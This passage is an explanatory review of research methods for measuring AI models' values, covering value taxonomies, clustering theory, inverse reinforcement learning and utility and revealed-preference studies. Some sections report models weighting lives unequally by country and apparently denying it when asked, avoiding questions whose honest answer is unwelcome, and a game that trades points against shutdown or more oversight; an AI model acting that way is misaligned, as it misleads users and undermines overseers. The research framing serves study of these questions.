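In the example this is −4 + 4 = 0, and a researcher who pooled all four conversations would find no relationship at all.

Something similar could easily happen with real models. A capable model might write kinder and more accurate answers than a weak one, and a model told to desire power might neglect both kindness and accuracy. The user with the brother couldn't learn from either case whether a kinder draft is likely to be less frank. She would need the comparison between conversations for that. A company choosing between two models would learn more from the comparison between their averages.

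## How much structure do these methods bring in themselves?

Researchers who start from a model's own text choose whether to compare conversations, as Anthropic did, or models, as Ye and colleagues did. They also decide what counts as a value, which conversations to read, what makes two values similar and how many groups to form. Results from mathematics and computer science show that they have to make at least some of these decisions.

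### Similarity depends on which properties count

Suppose a researcher wants to know which two of three labels, caution, rigor and boldness, are most alike. She might count the properties each pair shares, but if she gives every possible property equal weight, all the pairs tie. This is the ugly duckling theorem. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats it as one case of a more general result about how our conclusions depend on our language.

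The proof treats a property as the set of things that have it. Three labels can form eight sets: the empty set, three sets with one label, three with two labels and one with all three. Caution and rigor are together in two of these, the set containing only the pair and the set containing all three. Caution and boldness are also together in two, and so are rigor and boldness. In general, any two of n distinct objects share exactly

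2^(n − 2)

properties, because a set that contains both can include or leave out each of the other n − 2 objects. Among the 3,307 labels that Huang and colleagues collected, "empathy" therefore shares as many properties with "compassion" as with "architectural clarity". By the same count, Hans Christian Andersen's ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

Some groupings can still be better than others. Most of the properties counted are useless, such as "is either empathy or architectural clarity". A researcher has to give some properties more weight than others, but the data then determine which labels share those properties.

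Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, proposes to weight each set by how easy it is to describe. If a computer program of length |p| generates the set, the weight is

w = e^(−β|p|)

where β controls how strongly the measure favours short programs. At β = 0 all programs count equally and the tie returns. At β = ln 2, a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.

Simplicity is less independent of human theories of values than it seems, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which Watanabe puts alongside the ugly duckling, illustrates the problem. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examined it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody did. This definition needs a date, but people who had grown up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define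 "green". Likewise, a language with a single command for "things people say to nervous beginners" would make a group containing caution and encouragement look simple.

### What a clustering rule has to give up

Once the researcher has distances between labels, she needs a rule that turns them into groups. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no rule can have three properties that all seem reasonable. If f(d) is the grouping that a rule produces from the distances d, they are:

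- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same positive number λ leaves the grouping unchanged, so f(λd) = f(d).
- *Consistency*: the grouping stays the same if items in the same group move closer together and items in different groups move further apart.
- *Richness*: every possible grouping is the result of some set of distances.

A rule can have any two of these. The table shows how the results of a simple rule that keeps joining the nearest groups depend on when it stops.

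| When the rule stops | Property it lacks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| When five groups remain | Richness | It returns five groups even if the labels fall naturally into three or nine |
| When the nearest groups are more than a fixed distance apart | Scale invariance | The same distances in different units can give different groups |
| When the nearest groups are further apart than a fixed fraction of the largest distance | Consistency | Moving one group further away can cause others to merge |

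Huang and colleagues gave up richness when they asked for five top-level groups. The target would have been five whatever the pattern in Claude's values.

In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David attribute the impossibility largely to how Kleinberg set up the problem. They describe six tight groups that move further apart until they form three obvious pairs. The six groups are still as good a clustering as before, but the three pairs are now a better one. Kleinberg's consistency condition would still require the rule to return the six groups.

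They suggest scoring groupings instead of defining a single correct rule. Moving groups apart must then never lower the score of the existing grouping, but it may raise the score of another grouping by more. With this change, all three conditions are compatible. One score that satisfies them uses one item from each group as its centre and averages the following ratio over the other items:

distance to the nearest centre / distance to the second-nearest centre

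A label that is 0.2 from its own centre and 0.8 from the next closest has a ratio of 0.25. A label halfway between two centres has a ratio of 1, so a lower average ratio indicates clearer groups.

This is a good answer to the claim that Kleinberg showed clustering is meaningless. A researcher could score groupings of Claude's values into four, five and six clusters and report whether one is clearly better. But she would have to choose a scoring method. Ackerman and Ben-David give several that satisfy their conditions, and these may not all favour the same grouping.

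### Why behaviour alone does not fix preferences

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible unless the researcher assumes something about how rational the agent is. They separate an agent into a reward function R, which describes how much the agent wants each outcome, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The agent's behaviour is π = p(R).

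Suppose a model recommends the riskier job in every career dilemma that a researcher gives it. Perhaps it values growth and chooses well. But it might value security and always choose whatever serves security worst, or it might value nothing and simply have a habit of recommending the riskier job. The perverse explanation always fits as well as the sensible one. Let p′ be a planner that does whatever p would do with the opposite wants, so that p′(R) = p(−R). Then

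p′(−R) = p(R)

and the two explanations agree about every dilemma the researcher could ever invent. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help much either, because p′ is just p with a minus sign added. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a reasonable preference for simplicity leaves in play some wrong explanations with high regret, meaning that acting on them would turn out badly by the standard of what the agent really wants. They conclude that researchers need simple "normative" assumptions that can't come from observation alone.

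People make such assumptions all the time. When we see a man run toward a bus, we infer that he wants to catch it because we assume that his actions serve his goals. Without that assumption, his running would also be consistent with wanting to miss the bus. Interpretationists about the mind similarly assume that an agent is broadly rational.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the researcher wants to do. Someone who only wants to predict the model's next answer can use any of these sets of preferences, which the blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* calls "prediction-identical". But a developer who tried to make the model care less about growth would be making a serious mistake if the model had never cared about it.

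A later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), works out how much ambiguity remains under several popular models of behaviour, and how wrong those models can be before the inferences fail. It concludes that researchers can't realistically eliminate the ambiguity or the errors in the models completely, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

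### One set of conversations, two groupings

An invented example shows how the choice of similarity measure can determine the result. A labelling model reads six conversations and labels the first three "caution" and "rigor" and the last three "boldness" and "encouragement".

To group the labels by meaning, the researcher needs an embedding for each word. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough here. The first number represents how much the word has to do with risk, the second how much it has to do with judging someone's work, and the third whether it suggests holding back or pushing ahead:

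- caution = (3, 0, 1)
- boldness = (3, 0, −1)
- rigor = (0, 3, 1)
- encouragement = (0, 3, −1)

A standard measure of similarity between embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The cosine for caution and boldness is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The table compares each pair's cosine with its correlation across the six conversations.

| Pair | Similarity in meaning | Correlation across conversations |
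|---|---|---|
| Caution and boldness | 0.8 | −1 |
| Rigor and encouragement | 0.8 | −1 |
| Caution and rigor | 0.1 | 1 |
| Boldness and encouragement | 0.1 | 1 |
| Caution and encouragement | −0.1 | −1 |
| Boldness and rigor | −0.1 | −1 |

If the researcher groups the labels by meaning, caution goes with boldness and rigor goes with encouragement. She might call these groups "attitudes to risk" and "feedback". If she groups them by co-occurrence, caution goes with rigor and boldness goes with encouragement, and she might call the groups "careful" and "enthusiastic". The two methods have no pairs in common, although the conversations are the same.

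Counting how often a heading appears can mislead when the heading covers opposites. "Attitudes to risk" would appear in all six conversations, and the count would hide that the model was cautious in three and bold in the other three. Factor methods can avoid this by giving opposites different signs. In Ye and colleagues' results, for example, adventure loads on risk-taking at 0.798 and safety at −0.653.

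Co-occurrence also has a weakness, because it depends on which conversations are in the sample. Suppose the researcher adds three conversations with nervous beginners, in which the model is both cautious and encouraging. The correlation between caution and rigor drops from 1 to 0.5, even though the model hasn't changed. The similarity in meaning between caution and boldness stays at 0.8, but it reflects how people generally use those words rather than how this model behaved.

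A developer needs the grouping by meaning to find out how often a model deals with risk, while a user needs the grouping by co-occurrence to find out whether a cautious answer is also likely to be rigorous.

### Decisions between the conversation and the taxonomy

Real studies involve several more decisions. Suppose a user sends Claude her first short story and asks whether it is ready for a magazine. Claude praises the dialogue, lists five problems with the plot and suggests another draft.

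The values the labelling model finds in this reply depend on the definition in its prompt. Huang and colleagues' main definition was broad enough for almost any competent reply to count as helpful. When they counted only stated values, helpfulness was not among the prominent labels. The main prompt also asked for labels "as accurate and precise as possible". This would encourage labels such as "narrative coherence" rather than "quality", and may partly explain why there were thousands of them.

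The filter for subjective conversations had already shaped the sample. Its prompt lists both "Should I change careers?" and "What's the best way to scale our database?" as examples of subjective questions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that discussions of software often involve technical preferences rather than deeper values. Including such conversations probably helped make practical values the largest group. The filter also kept 62.1% of Claude 3 Opus's conversations but 43.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

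All the labels are short English phrases, although the conversations are in many languages. Huang and colleagues warn that this may underrepresent other cultures' perspectives. For instance, the Japanese word *enryo* means holding back out of consideration for others. A labelling model might translate it as "restraint", "modesty" or "politeness", and these could easily end up in three different groups. The embedding program receives only the English phrase, so it cannot recover the original meaning.

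The choice of similarity cut-off in an embedding can also determine whether a value is counted as present. Ye and colleagues reported that three of Schwartz's types were missing from the ValueLex words. They counted a type as missing if no word's similarity to it reached 0.53, a threshold they took from earlier research. With a lower threshold, they might have found some of the missing types.

Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, grouped the reasons people gave for judgments such as whether a text was toxic. They suggest choosing the number of groups either by reading summaries of the groups or by checking which number gives the best predictions on separate data. Reading summaries favours groups that are easy to describe, which may not be the ones that best fit the data. Checking predictions is a better test, because a number that seems sensible can still give poor predictions.

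The names given to groups can affect the structure. In Huang and colleagues' procedure, each round of grouping works from the names and descriptions that the previous round produced. The group containing the short story's labels may join the practical values if it is called "artistic quality", but the personal ones if it is called "creative expression". The researchers made corrections by hand only after the program had built the hierarchy, too late to change this effect.

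### Claude as the judge of Claude

Claude models labelled the conversations in both of the large studies of Claude. Huang and colleagues warn that Claude may be predisposed to find helpful behaviour, because its training emphasises helpfulness. They didn't tell the labelling model that the assistant was Claude, though they admit that this was often recognisable. They also argue that Claude may understand the principles behind its own answers better than another model would. That is plausible, but while this understanding could help Claude recognise subtle signs of honesty, it could also lead Claude to read honesty into an ordinary answer because it expects to find it.

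The effect on the counts could be large. If a value is really present in a share t of conversations, and the labelling model finds it in a share s of those and wrongly reports it in a share f of the rest, the observed rate is

observed rate = s·t + f·(1 − t)

Suppose a value is present in 10% of conversations and the labelling model finds 90% of the real cases. The observed rate is 22.5% if the model also wrongly reports the value in 15% of the other conversations, but 10.8% if it does so in only 2%. A labelling model with a slightly low threshold for reporting helpfulness could therefore double how common helpfulness appears to be.

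Labelling errors can also create correlations between values. A labelling model that has just written "warmth" may be more likely to add "encouragement", whether or not the answer contains any. The two values would then be correlated in the data even if they were unrelated in Claude's answers, and an axis computed from the data would group them. In Anthropic's comparison of three models, one of the three also did the labelling. If it gave its own style more favourable labels, some of the apparent differences between the models would come from the labelling.

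Ye and colleagues used different models, but these had built-in assumptions too. Kaleido, the model that named the values, comes from research on the values, rights and duties that people bring to everyday situations. Its vocabulary was fairly small, with only 361 different labels among the 62,762 it assigned in one collection. In tests, three human annotators unanimously approved 91% of its suggestions. But a model that has learned to name human values may describe whatever it finds in human terms. So although the study used no explicit list at this stage, Kaleido's vocabulary may have worked somewhat like one.

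### Schwartz's values among the subjects

The prompts in Ye and colleagues' study also brought in Schwartz's theory. Of the 20 prompts that told a model to desire something, 19 correspond exactly to the 19 values in the refined version of the theory, and the other is about animal welfare. The prompt for societal security, for example, tells the model to desire living in a safe and stable society.

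About 90% of the 693 subjects were therefore models instructed to value something on Schwartz's list. This was a reasonable way to get a wide range of answers, and earlier research had tested the prompts. But factor analysis identifies the main ways subjects differ, and the researchers had made many of these subjects differ in ways Schwartz had defined.

The second factor, risk-taking, looks like a product of this design. It correlates at about 0.6 with self-direction and stimulation, and at −0.78, −0.72 and −0.57 with security, conformity and tradition. These two groups of values are the two sides of Schwartz's opposition between openness to change and conservation. The models might have shown the same opposition without the prompts, but this study can't show that they would. Rationality is more convincing as a discovery, because none of the 21 prompts asked a model to be logical or objective.

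Researchers could test this with prompts unrelated to Schwartz, such as descriptions of occupations or excerpts from ordinary users' instructions. If a risk-taking factor reappeared, the 19 prompts would be a much less likely explanation for it.

### The cost of a fixed list

A list made for humans can be just as misleading. Huang and colleagues cite several researchers who question the use of human tests on language models. Among them, Florian Dorner, Tom Sühr and colleagues found in 2023 that models often agree with opposite statements in personality tests, such as "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". When they prompted models to take on different personalities, the answers did not separate clearly into the five factors that psychologists find in people.

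If a test's factors don't hold for a model, the model's scores lose their usual meaning. Suppose a test asks for agreement from 1 to 5 with "I am outgoing" and "I am reserved", and reverses the second answer before averaging. A person who answers 3 and 3 scores 3, which suggests they are moderately outgoing. A model that answers 5 and 5 gets the same score, but its answers mainly show that it tends to agree with statements.

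This research was about personality rather than values. Ye and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing how well Schwartz's values and their own five factors fitted the data from their 693 subjects. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies which values belong to which factor and then measures how well this structure reproduces the correlations in the data.

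Two common measures of fit are the comparative fit index (CFI) and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA):

CFI = 1 − (χ²ₘ − dfₘ) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

RMSEA = √((χ²ₘ − dfₘ) / (dfₘ(n − 1)))

Here χ² measures the mismatch between a model and the data, df is the model's degrees of freedom, and n is the number of subjects. The subscript m refers to the structure the researcher is testing, and 0 to a baseline in which all the values are unrelated. A high CFI means the tested structure fits the data much better than the baseline does. A low RMSEA means little mismatch per degree of freedom. Researchers usually look for a CFI of at least 0.90 or 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.08 or 0.06.

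| Value system | CFI (higher is better) | RMSEA (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's four broad groups | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Schwartz's ten types | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ye and colleagues' five factors | 0.68 | 0.12 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that their own system fits better. It has a better CFI than the other two systems but the worst RMSEA, and none of the three comes close to the usual standards. Those standards are hard to meet for a model with around a hundred variables, but a CFI of 0.68 is still far below 0.90.

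The comparison was fair to Schwartz in one respect. Ye and colleagues built their system from half of the data and tested it on the other half, so chance patterns in the first half couldn't give their system an advantage. But if they divided the subjects at random, most models and prompts would be in both halves, and the test would be less independent than one with new models.

In other respects the comparison favoured their own system. An embedding model decided which of Schwartz's headings each value belonged to, so a poor fit could be the fault of this sorting rather than the theory. The two systems also seem to have faced different tasks. Ye and colleagues report two further statistics, AIC and BIC, which penalise a model for its number of parameters, k. The difference between them is

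BIC − AIC = k(ln n − 2)

With n = 693, the published figures imply about 252 parameters for Schwartz's four groups and 194 for the five factors. Four correlated factors covering all 123 values would need 123 loadings, 123 error terms and 6 correlations, a total of 252. Five correlated factors covering 92 values would need 92 loadings, 92 error terms and 10 correlations, a total of 194, and 92 is the number of values left after Ye and colleagues removed those that didn't fit clearly into one of their factors. So the model using Schwartz's groups apparently had to account for 31 values that the five-factor model left out.

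The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a structure taken from models' answers describes the models better than Schwartz's does, and stronger evidence that neither structure describes them well.

### Assumptions that researchers can change

Supporters of bottom-up methods can accept that every method makes assumptions and still argue that theirs can be tested. If a researcher scores a model on Schwartz's ten types, she will get ten scores whether or not the types suit the model. In a bottom-up study, she can change the labelling model, the embedding or the number of groups and see whether the result changes. A group that still appears after all of these changes is unlikely to be the product of any one choice.

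This is a good argument, but it depends on researchers making the changes. They can also test a fixed list, as Ye and colleagues did with Schwartz's, or try several lists on the same model. A study is informative if its structure could have failed, and that structure has little chance to fail when a bottom-up study runs its procedure only once.

The table sets out the main checks and the closest that researchers have come to them in the studies described so far.

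| Decision | Check | What researchers have done |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a value | Relabel the conversations under another definition | Huang and colleagues also counted stated values only, and the leading labels changed |
| Labelling model | Use people and other developers' models to label independently | Six people reviewed Claude's labels for 80 conversations |
| Embedding | Regroup the same labels using other embeddings | A later study regrouped Huang and colleagues' 266 small groups and got four categories that only partly matched the original five |
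| Number of groups | Compare the quality of a range of numbers | Ye and colleagues checked how much each extra factor explained, while Huang and colleagues chose five in advance |
| Sample | Test the structure on new data | Ye and colleagues held back half of their data, and Huang and colleagues got very similar results from Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

The similar results from Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest that the findings don't depend on the particular sample, since they come from about 300,000 conversations in a different week. But the similarity doesn't show that the labelling is accurate, because any bias in the labelling procedure could have affected both samples in the same way.

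Ye and colleagues also measured the values of 17 models with a second set of questions, designed to provoke unsafe answers. The correlation between a model's two sets of scores averaged 0.87, but was only 0.19 for one early Mistral model. This suggests that most models' scores don't depend much on which of the two question sets the researchers use. To test whether the five factors are robust, they would need to repeat the factor analysis on the new answers and see whether the same five emerged.

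Researchers who compare groupings also need a measure of agreement. The *Rand index* is the share of pairs that two groupings treat alike, by putting them together in both or apart in both. In the example with six conversations, the four labels form six pairs. The two groupings agree about only two of these, caution with encouragement and boldness with rigor, which are apart in both. The index is 2/6, or about 0.33. Some agreement would happen by chance, so researchers usually adjust it:

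adjusted index = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Two random ways of dividing four labels into pairs would have an average index of 5/9, or about 0.56. The adjusted index is therefore −0.5, which is worse than chance. An adjusted index near 1 across many embeddings and labelling models would be strong evidence that the groups don't depend on which embedding or labelling model is used.

A single study could make many such comparisons by combining three definitions, three labelling models, three embeddings and four settings for the number of groups, which would give 108 taxonomies of the same conversations. The researchers could then report how often each pair of values ended up in the same group. If "honesty" and "accuracy" were grouped together in 100 of the 108 taxonomies, and "honesty" and "warmth" in 50, readers would have more reason to trust the first connection. But comparing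 the taxonomies wouldn't reveal an assumption that they all share. For example, if every labelling model wrote English phrases and had learned from similar text, all 108 taxonomies could have the same cultural bias.

For axes that come from co-occurrence, researchers can also shuffle each value at random across the conversations, which keeps its frequency but removes its connection with the other values. If the axes explain no more of the original data than of the shuffled data, there is no reason to believe in them. Shuffling can't detect false connections created by a labelling model that tends to write certain words together, because it removes them along with the real ones. To detect them, researchers could have one model label only warmth and another label only rigor, with neither given the other's labels. If the two values still tended to exclude each other, the cause could not be a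 single labelling model's tendency to choose between them.

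## Do a model's choices fit together as values should?

Suppose a user has £500 to give away and asks a model about a local food bank, library and animal shelter. The model praises all three, so a labelling model might record compassion, learning and kindness to animals. These expressed values don't help her decide, because the model can praise one cause without ranking it above the others. She would learn more by asking it to choose between them. If the model ranks the food bank first, it should keep choosing the food bank whichever alternative she offers.

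The choices also have to fit together. If a model picks the food bank over the library, the library over the shelter and the shelter over the food bank, its choices form a cycle and no option is best. Preferences are *transitive* if they contain no cycles. Three options form three pairs, which allow eight patterns of choice. Two of the eight are cycles, so a model that chose by coin flips would produce a cycle in about 25% of triples.

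### A utility function for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this kind of order on a large scale. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options. 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only a sample, chosen to include outcomes that seemed close in value or had few comparisons so far.

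They then fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. It treats the utility of each outcome as varying a little from one choice to the next, along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the food bank has a mean utility of 1.0, the library has 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(0.6/√1.0) = Φ(0.6), or about 0.73, so the model should choose the food bank in about 73% of trials. With variances of 0.1 it would do so in about 91%. A program searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices, and the researchers check them against choices that the program has not used.

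Larger models gave more decisive answers, and their choices contained fewer cycles, with a rate below 1% in the largest. The fitted utilities also predicted their choices more accurately, and they came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its possible results. Mazeika and colleagues then asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in more than 60% of cases, so the ranking applies to some extent beyond questions that allow only two answers.

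The researchers also trained linear probes on the models' internal activations. The probes could estimate an outcome's utility from the activations for that outcome alone, and in larger models these estimates were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices. As with the Othello probes, this result alone doesn't show that the models use the information.

### Exchange rates between lives

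Fitted utilities imply rates at which a model would trade one good for another. For each country X, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives saved, N, and fitted a curve:

U(N) = a·ln N + b

If a = 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for one of them, one life there has the same utility as ten lives in the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The researchers found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, valued about ten lives in the United States the same as one in Japan. They note that the model may deny having this preference if asked directly.

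The ranking of countries depends partly on the format of the question. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the ranking did not reappear when a model could also answer that it was indifferent. A forced choice may make a model's way of breaking ties look like a ranking of lives. The rates can also shift with the task.

Mazeika and colleagues can detect some ties. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. The researchers infer that always answering "A" indicates indifference, so they average over both orders and count such cases as 50–50. This improved the fit for many models. But the method can't detect a tie that a model breaks by picking the country that appears more often in its training text, because the model would pick the same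 country in both orders.

### Why a utility function comes cheap

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) cites the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs for the objection that representations of this kind are easy to construct. If a finite set of choices covers every pair of outcomes and contains no cycles, anyone can write down a utility function for it by numbering the outcomes from worst to best, but this only describes the order and doesn't explain it.

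If a model always chose the longer description, its choices would contain no cycles, and word count would be a perfect utility function for them, predicting even choices that the researchers had held back. But choosing by length wouldn't mean that the model valued the outcomes described. Accurate prediction on the same kind of question therefore doesn't rule out a surface pattern. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average across seven newer models, which is strong evidence that the choices are ordered but doesn't show why.

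Researchers can easily check for an effect of length. It is harder to rule out that a model ranks outcomes by how favourably people usually write about them. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, and they suggest that overlapping training text is the likely cause. They also had a model answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities for each one. The correlation was 0.98 between the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 between the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump. So the same model can produce conflicting rankings, depending on the character it plays.

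Mazeika and colleagues answer that a utility function has far more structure than a simple bias and can guide behaviour. A value learned from text can still be a value, just as one learned through upbringing can. But these replies only show that the model's order of preferences *could* reflect values. To find out whether it does, researchers have to test how far that order holds for new options and for choices with consequences.

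### Choices with consequences

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. The options included real Quora questions and work from various occupations. On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67) and stronger preferences (0.51). This supports the trend in *Utility Engineering*, with different options and a small consequence for each choice.

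The result weakened somewhat when the researchers excluded models with a strong position bias, meaning those that strongly favoured the first or second option. The correlation between capability and cycles was still −0.60 for Quora questions, but only −0.25 for occupational tasks, which is compatible with chance. The researchers prefer the results for all the models because they regard cycles as incoherent whether or not position bias causes them. Mazeika and colleagues would treat at least some of this behaviour as indifference. That interpretation is plausible when the bias disappears as soon as one option becomes clearly better, as it did with the car and the money.

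Choices of this kind can also conflict with what a model says. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The average effect was −310 points on the Elo scale, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. A model could express honesty in nearly every answer it gives and still avoid the questions on which honesty is difficult.

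Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. They told models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome in 51.2% of cases, about what chance would produce. A direct plea for effort raised the figure to 76.8%, so the models could do better. The fitted rankings did not act as incentives here, but this doesn't show that they are meaningless, because a conscientious writer might do equally good work whichever charity stood to receive the prize.

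*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) reports another experiment, in which eight models played six versions of a game. In five versions, choosing 3 earned the most points but brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight. In the sixth, choosing 2 earned free time instead. The researchers varied the severity of the penalty, or the amount of free time, from 0 to 10. Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, 26 showed no detectable trade-off and only five showed what the researchers call meaningful coherence. But in the prompt, the researchers gave the models the goal of maximising points, so a model that always chose 3 was consistently following its instructions. A missing trade-off is therefore at least as much evidence of indifference to shutdown as it is of incoherence.

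Researchers also have to allow for the model's beliefs, and a medical decision shows how much these can matter. Suppose a model has to decide whether a patient has a disease, and it thinks the probability is p. If it wants to keep the expected cost low, it should diagnose the disease when

p × cost of a missed case > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

A model that diagnoses a disease it considers 20% likely must regard a missed case as more than four times as bad as a false alarm. If it considers the disease 60% likely, it could make the same diagnosis even if it thought the two mistakes equally bad. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, therefore asked models for the probability separately, then estimated the weights on each kind of mistake that best explained their diagnoses. Decisions in four medical settings were substantially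 but imperfectly consistent with the estimated weights, and the models struggled to describe those weights accurately. Asking for the probability separately is a practical way to reduce the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, provided that a model's decisions depend on the probabilities it states.

### Making one option better

Ajayi and colleagues tested whether a model that prefers an outcome still prefers it when that outcome is improved. For example, a model that picks the animal shelter over the library should also pick a better-run shelter over the same library.

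They began with outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and kept those with a feature that could vary in quality. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a seven-step ladder for each, with the original outcome in the middle, three weaker versions below it and three stronger ones above. An invented ladder for the shelter might run from damp, crowded cages to spacious kennels and a full-time vet. People reviewed the ladders and marked 35 for revision. GPT-5.5 then audited 146 ladders, and 100 passed.

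The researchers compared every step with the same 30 outcomes. They asked for each choice 20 times, ten in each order, which makes 4,200 answers per ladder. For each ladder and comparison outcome, the share of trials in which the model chose each step forms a curve with seven points. The curve passes the test, called strict monotonicity, if it never falls:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

Ajayi and colleagues give (0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90) as an example of a curve that passes. If the fifth number were 0.48, the curve would fail, because the model would choose the fifth step slightly less often than the fourth. Each model produces 3,000 curves, and its score is the share that pass.

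The table shows the six models tested both with and without reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering. The last two columns give the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend, according to the Jonckheere–Terpstra test.

| Model | Passed, no reasoning | Passed, reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
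| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

The average over all 16 configurations was 59.5%. Larger models did not reliably score higher. Mini did better than Standard both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are, and that reasoning matters more than scale. The evidence that reasoning matters more comes mostly from the GPT-5.4 family. Reasoning made little difference to Opus and Nemotron, and it lowered GLM's score.

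In all six models, reasoning also reduced the share of curves with an upward trend, probably because it produced more flat curves. Flat curves are coherent, but they pass the test easily. If the comparison outcome were the end of a famine, a model might reject all seven versions of the shelter, and the resulting seven zeros would pass. For Opus with reasoning, 80.1% of curves passed but 58.0% had an upward trend, so at least 22.1% passed without a clear response to the ladder.

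Flat curves alone can't explain Nano's gain. With reasoning, at least 35.0% of its curves both passed and showed a trend, since 58.2% and 76.8% add up to 135%. Without reasoning, no more than 25.3% did both. For Mini and Standard, the published percentages don't establish a similar gain.

### Signs of order in the failures

A failed curve may still mostly rise. Ajayi and colleagues scored how closely each curve matched the nearest curve that never changes direction, with 1 for a perfect match. The average score was 0.932, but a curve that falls throughout would also score 1. The trend test is a better check because it detects only rises, and 77.2% of curves showed one.

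They also tested whether the steps of a ladder help to predict new choices. For each ladder, they fitted this equation to 80% of the pairs:

Pr(model chooses the ladder outcome) = σ(α + β(t − 4) + γ)

Here t is the outcome's step on the ladder, from 1 to 7, β is the effect of moving up one step, α is a baseline for the ladder, and γ accounts for how hard each comparison outcome is to beat. The function σ turns the sum into a probability. The researchers then tested the equation on the remaining 20% of pairs using the AUC, which is the probability that the equation scores a random trial in which the model chose the ladder outcome higher than a random trial in which it didn't.

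The average AUC was 91.8%. When the researchers shuffled the steps, so that only the difficulty of the comparison outcome could help prediction, the average fell to 66.4%. Models therefore respond to improvements in a way that carries over to pairs that were not used to fit the equation, but many of them do not respond consistently at every step.

### Whether the test is too strict

A test of strict monotonicity can, by chance, fail someone whose preferences are perfectly ordered. Suppose her true probabilities of choosing each step are those in the passing example, and she makes 20 independent choices at each step. Her observed share would have a roughly 7% to 19% chance of dropping at any given step. Since it could drop at any of six steps, fewer than half of her curves would pass.

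This matters less for the models than it would for people. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer, so repeated trials in the same order should mostly agree. Many win rates will therefore be close to 0, 0.5 or 1. A fall from 1 to 0.5 is a large change, because it means that the model changed its answer in all the trials that used one of the two orders.

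More fundamentally, even choices that follow the Thurstonian model exactly can fail the test. Suppose the library has a mean utility of 0 and a variance of 0.5, the fourth version of the shelter has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.5, and the fifth has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 1.5. The language model then chooses the fourth version over the library with probability Φ(1.0), about 0.84, and the fifth over the library with probability Φ(1.2/√2), about 0.80. The curve falls even though the fifth version has a higher mean utility than the fourth and the language model prefers it.

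A fall that crosses 50% is more serious because, under the Thurstonian model, an outcome wins more than half the time exactly when its mean is higher. If a model usually picks the fourth version over the library, the library over the fifth, and the fifth over the fourth, no set of means and variances can reproduce its choices. A fairer score would count only these reversals and ignore falls like the one from 0.84 to 0.80. Ajayi and colleagues define a similar measure, which counts curves that clearly cross 50% more than once, but they base their main conclusions on strict monotonicity.

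### Ladders that models wrote and judged

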